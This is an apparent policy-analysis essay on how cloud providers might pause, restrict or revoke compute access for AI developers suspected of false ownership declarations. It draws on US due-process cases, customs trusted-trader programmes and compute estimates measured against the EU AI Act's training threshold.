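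In *Memphis Light v. Craft* (1978), a utility owned by the city of Memphis repeatedly disconnected a family after confusion over two sets of meters. The Court held that the family had a property interest because state law allowed the utility to cut customers off only for cause. Before disconnecting them, the city therefore had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee who could correct mistakes. A cloud provider could voluntarily offer the same safeguard at fairly low cost.

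Most disputes over compute would fall between these cases. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Court held that a government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was in effect the government's. Closing an account because BIS ordered it would probably meet that test, but a closure under the provider's own identification programme probably would not, even if the law required the provider to have such a programme. The government could therefore avoid much of its duty to hear customers by fining careless providers and letting them decide which accounts to close.

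*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) helps customers a little more. Federal rules let private railways run some drug tests on workers without requiring them. The Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made plain that it wanted them. A customer could make the same argument against a rule that encouraged providers to cut off a certain type of account.

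Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, show how hard it can be to tell a supplier's own decision from the government's. Commerce was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export controls, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The timing suggests that the request influenced Nvidia. But Commerce's request for records was not an order to stop selling, and Nvidia had its own reasons to avoid a company under investigation, so Megaspeed would probably struggle to show that the government had made the decision.

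ABP Live reports that Nvidia has also said it won't sell to customers that rent out more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. BIS uses the same 50 per cent threshold in the preamble to its November rule, where it interprets an older restriction on buying chips for a Chinese company. A data centre that Nvidia refused could argue that Nvidia was enforcing the government's reading of the law without having any of the government's duties. Nvidia could reply that following a legal interpretation is ordinary caution.

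A customer that proves the government was responsible must also show that it has a protected interest. A contract that the provider may end with 30 days' notice supplies a weak one. A customer that has reserved processors for three years at a fixed price has a stronger claim. The 2024 proposal also concerns foreign customers, some of whom may have no constitutional rights, since *Jifry* left that question open for foreigners living abroad.

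The law aside, letting the provider decide has good practical advantages. The provider can act within minutes, and it knows which machines the customer is using and what it could safely switch off. But it may not be neutral, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and rent processors to companies that compete with those models. A provider also bears little of the loss from a wrongful cut-off, because its contract caps what it owes.

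A government agency can obtain corporate records and intelligence that a provider never sees, and it doesn't compete with the customer. It can also act against a customer at every provider at once, which helps only if it has the facts right. CBP's two-year delay over one air carrier suggests an agency may be too slow to be in charge during the first few days. Agencies also have their own aims. The companies that lost VEU status had done nothing wrong, and Anthropic lost its place in a supply chain after a dispute over contract terms.

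A sensible compromise is to let the provider take short, reversible measures but leave lasting decisions to someone else. That could be an agency if the customer may have broken the law, or an independent reviewer named in the contract if the customer has only broken the provider's terms. The provider would then have less to gain from a weak accusation, because it could not permanently exclude the customer by itself.

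### Thirty days on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a Norwegian AI developer rents 10,000 accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI, from an American provider. The developer has verified status and has declared that no individual owns 25 per cent of it. A company register shows that one investor holds 20 per cent in his own name and 10 per cent through a company he controls, for a total of 30 per cent. The provider flags the declaration as false.

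The developer may have hidden the investor, or its lawyer may have forgotten to add the two holdings together. The investor may instead have sold some shares last month, in which case the register is out of date and the declaration is true. The provider can't tell which happened from the register alone, but the developer could probably prove a sale within an hour by sending the contract.

Customs law offers two tests for a false statement. The CTPAT rule covers only deliberate lies. The EU's annulment rule also covers carelessness, but it would apply to the lawyer who forgot to disclose an owner only if the provider would have refused the customer had it known about him, for example because he was holding the shares for a sanctioned company.

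How much can the developer do while the provider finds out? Assume that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 at the precision commonly used for training. Then:

- 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second;
- 4 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10²³ operations per day.

The EU's AI Act sets a suitable threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer, including on testing and security.

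| Time before the customer must stop | Where the period comes from | Operations possible | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Google's time to correct some policy violations | 3.5 × 10²³ | 3.5 per cent |
| 15 days | TSA's notice to a freight forwarder | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 52 per cent |
| 30 days | EU customs' notice to an AEO | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 104 per cent |
| 90 days | BIS's licence deadline for existing data centres | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 311 per cent |

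With the notice period an AEO gets, the developer could train a model from scratch past the threshold before the provider was allowed to act. With TSA's notice period, it could complete about half the training needed to reach the threshold. If the developer had already used 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a model when the provider flagged it, it would need less than six days to pass the threshold. With accelerators twice as fast, reaching the threshold from scratch would take about 14 days.

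California's law on frontier AI developers uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which these 10,000 accelerators would take about 289 days to reach. Thirty days' notice is much less alarming by that measure. The two thresholds only show that periods designed for warehouses and freight forwarders can cover a large part of a serious training run. Neither marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and crossing one is not an offence.

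The November rule instead limits the combined speed of the chips a customer can use. The limit of 12 million TPP is estimated to equal roughly 750 H100s, and the developer has about 13 times that many. A customer just below the limit would need about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at the assumed speed, so giving it 30 days' notice would carry little risk of this kind.

### A graduated response

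The provider has a plausible accusation but doesn't know whether the customer is dangerous, so it could start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only as the evidence justifies them. The table sets out one possible sequence, which uses the best parts of the existing programmes. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Timing | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new capacity | At once | OpenAI withheld new models from Cursor during its notice period | Little |
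| Pause and checkpoint running jobs | Within 1 day, if the evidence is strong enough | CBP pauses a CTPAT member's benefits | Saving unfinished work |
| Preserve data and logs | At once | Microsoft and AWS normally keep a former customer's data for a time | Keeping it through an accusation and an appeal |
| State reasons | With the pause | TSA's notices; Article 17 of the Digital Services Act | Little |
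| Hear a reply | Within 5 days, or longer if the customer asks | TSA's 15 days; EU customs' 30 | The speed |
| Restore, restrict or revoke | Within 2 days of the reply | AEO and CTPAT decisions | The deadline |

The first step does an honest customer very little harm, so a provider could take it on suspicion alone. BIS has drawn a similar distinction between new chips and chips already in use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS issued guidance telling bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they had. But this step, a freeze, does not affect the 10,000 accelerators the developer already has.

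Pausing a training run in progress has no real precedent in customs or aviation. CBP can put a trucking firm in the slow lane without affecting the goods inside the truck, but a training run that stops abruptly loses all progress since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. Developers usually save checkpoints at regular intervals. If a developer using 10,000 machines saves one every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour's work on those machines. The provider can switch off the machines but may not be able to save a checkpoint itself, because the customer controls the software. The contract should therefore require regular checkpoints, or the provider should give the customer an hour or two to save one before the shutdown.

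The idle time costs much more. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, the machines cost $480,000 a day. If the provider pauses them on day 1, receives a reply on day 6 and decides on day 8, an honest developer loses seven days and about $3.4 million of computing, and also bears any harm from finishing its model late.

Whether pausing jobs is worthwhile depends on how often the provider's suspicions are wrong. Let *h* be the share of flagged customers that are honest, *L* the loss a pause causes an honest customer, and *D* the average harm it prevents when the customer is dishonest. The pause is worthwhile if (1 − *h*) × *D* is greater than *h* × *L*. If *L* is $3.4 million, *D* must exceed $3.4 million when half of flagged customers are honest, but about $30 million when nine in ten are. A provider should therefore pause jobs only when it has both a document such as the register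 entry and some reason to think the hidden owner matters, so a freeze would be enough for the retired dentist.

A provider could also stop charging during the pause, because an honest customer would otherwise pay for machines it couldn't use. This provider would then give up $480,000 a day, so it would have a reason to decide quickly and to avoid pausing customers on weak evidence. The trusted-trader programmes have no equivalent.

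The statement of reasons should include the register entry, its date and the declaration it contradicts. Seko waited 25 days for facts of this kind. A developer that receives them on day 1 can answer well within five days. If it needs more time, it can ask for it and stay paused, much as an AEO proposes its own timetable for repairs. Five days would be hard to defend if the provider sent 200 pages of evidence. In *Sopropé* the Court of Justice left open whether even eight days was enough.

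If nobody decides by day 8, the pause should lapse, as an AEO suspension does, unless the reviewer extends it once in writing. The freeze could continue even if the pause lapses. A dishonest customer might resume work because the reviewer was slow, but without a time limit, a pause based on suspicion could in effect become a revocation that nobody had to justify.

The final decision could fall between restoring full access and closing the account. The reviewer could restore full access and correct the declaration if the lawyer had made a mistake. It could ask for a corrective action plan, perhaps with an outside check of the company's ownership every six months. It could also revoke the verified status and let the developer continue as an ordinary customer with, say, 500 accelerators, which would take about 579 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The developer's fallback would then be about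 as mild as that of a CTPAT member who loses trusted status. Closing the account makes sense if the owner is under sanctions or the developer lied to hide him.

After a revocation, the developer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The 30 working days that CBP uses for its electronic filing system would be a reasonable deadline. The provider should keep the checkpoints until the appeal ends, because winning would be of little use to the developer if its half-trained model had already been deleted.

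### Objections to pausing a customer

A pause may hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Suppose the Norwegian developer uses 7,000 accelerators for training and 3,000 to run a translation service for hospitals. Switching off all 10,000 would leave the hospitals without translation because of an entry in a share register. The provider could instead pause only the 7,000 used for training. A dishonest developer might move its training to the other 3,000, but those could perform only about 7 × 10²³ operations in a week, or 7 per cent of the EU threshold. The provider might also notice the move, because machines training one large model usually exchange far more data with each other than machines answering users.

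If the developer loses its account, its users need time to move. Under CBP's rules, an examination station that loses its status must send the goods on its premises elsewhere for inspection. A provider could similarly keep the 3,000 accelerators running for 30 days under closer monitoring while the hospitals find another service.

Telling a customer about an investigation can also help it hide what it has done, because it could delete its logs or copy its model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes, so even 24 hours' notice would be far too long. The provider should preserve the logs before it sends the letter, and where it has strong evidence it should also block very large outgoing transfers.

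Blocking transfers stops the developer from reaching its own property, and none of the existing programmes offers a good precedent for that. A hold of about a week seems defensible if the provider keeps the files safe. A longer hold should require a court order or an agency's decision. If law enforcement asked the provider to keep quiet, it could borrow the exception for fraud investigations in EU customs law. But the customer would keep computing in the meantime, so secrecy is hard to combine with a pause.

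A developer that loses one provider may go to another. According to the Department of Commerce, commenters warned before it wrote its 2024 proposal that American providers would lose business under special measures because foreign customers might move to foreign companies. The proposal also left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The November rule makes switching harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries, because it covers American chips in data centres anywhere and counts linked sites together, including those linked only digitally. It would not stop a Norwegian developer with an undeclared Norwegian owner from switching.

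However, moving to another provider takes time, because few will have 10,000 accelerators free on short notice and a new provider would presumably ask about ownership too. If finding replacements takes a month, a suspension by one provider still prevents about 10²⁵ operations, which is useful even if the developer eventually moves.

Competitors might also exploit the system. If an anonymous email were enough to trigger a seven-day pause, a rival could cost the developer $3.4 million without good reason. But competitors sometimes have good information. A rival pencil maker prompted CBP's case against Royal Brush, and CBP's officers then found evidence of relabelling. A provider should therefore treat a tip as a reason to check the register, not as evidence. If the tip came from a competitor, the provider should tell the reviewer, and also the developer unless that would put someone at risk.

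Providers could share a list of customers they have cut off, which would make it harder for those customers to move to another provider. The 2024 proposal would allow some of this sharing. It limits who may see customer records, but under the text in AGORA those limits need not apply when a provider shares "threat information" with other American providers. The EU's air cargo database already works in a similar way.

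A mistaken rejection does much more harm when providers share a list. Suppose that three providers each wrongly reject 2 per cent of honest customers. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject an honest customer is 0.0008 per cent. If they all copy the first provider's decision, the chance is 2 per cent, or 2,500 times as high. The real difference would be smaller, because even without a shared list the providers would consult many of the same registers and make some of the same mistakes. Nvidia's no-sell list may already have some of this effect, because so many data centres depend on its chips.

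Providers could reduce the damage by sharing facts rather than conclusions. If an entry says "The Norwegian register showed a 30 per cent owner on 3 March, and the customer disputes this", another provider can re-examine the evidence, whereas it might respond to "revoked for fraud" by refusing the customer without checking. Providers should also send the entry to the customer, and send corrections as quickly as they sent the accusation. For accusations of dishonesty, they could copy the CTPAT rule that delays publication until the appeal is over. Applied strictly, that rule would leave other providers uninformed for weeks, so the provider making the accusation might share the disputed fact privately at once and wait for the appeal before calling anyone a fraud.
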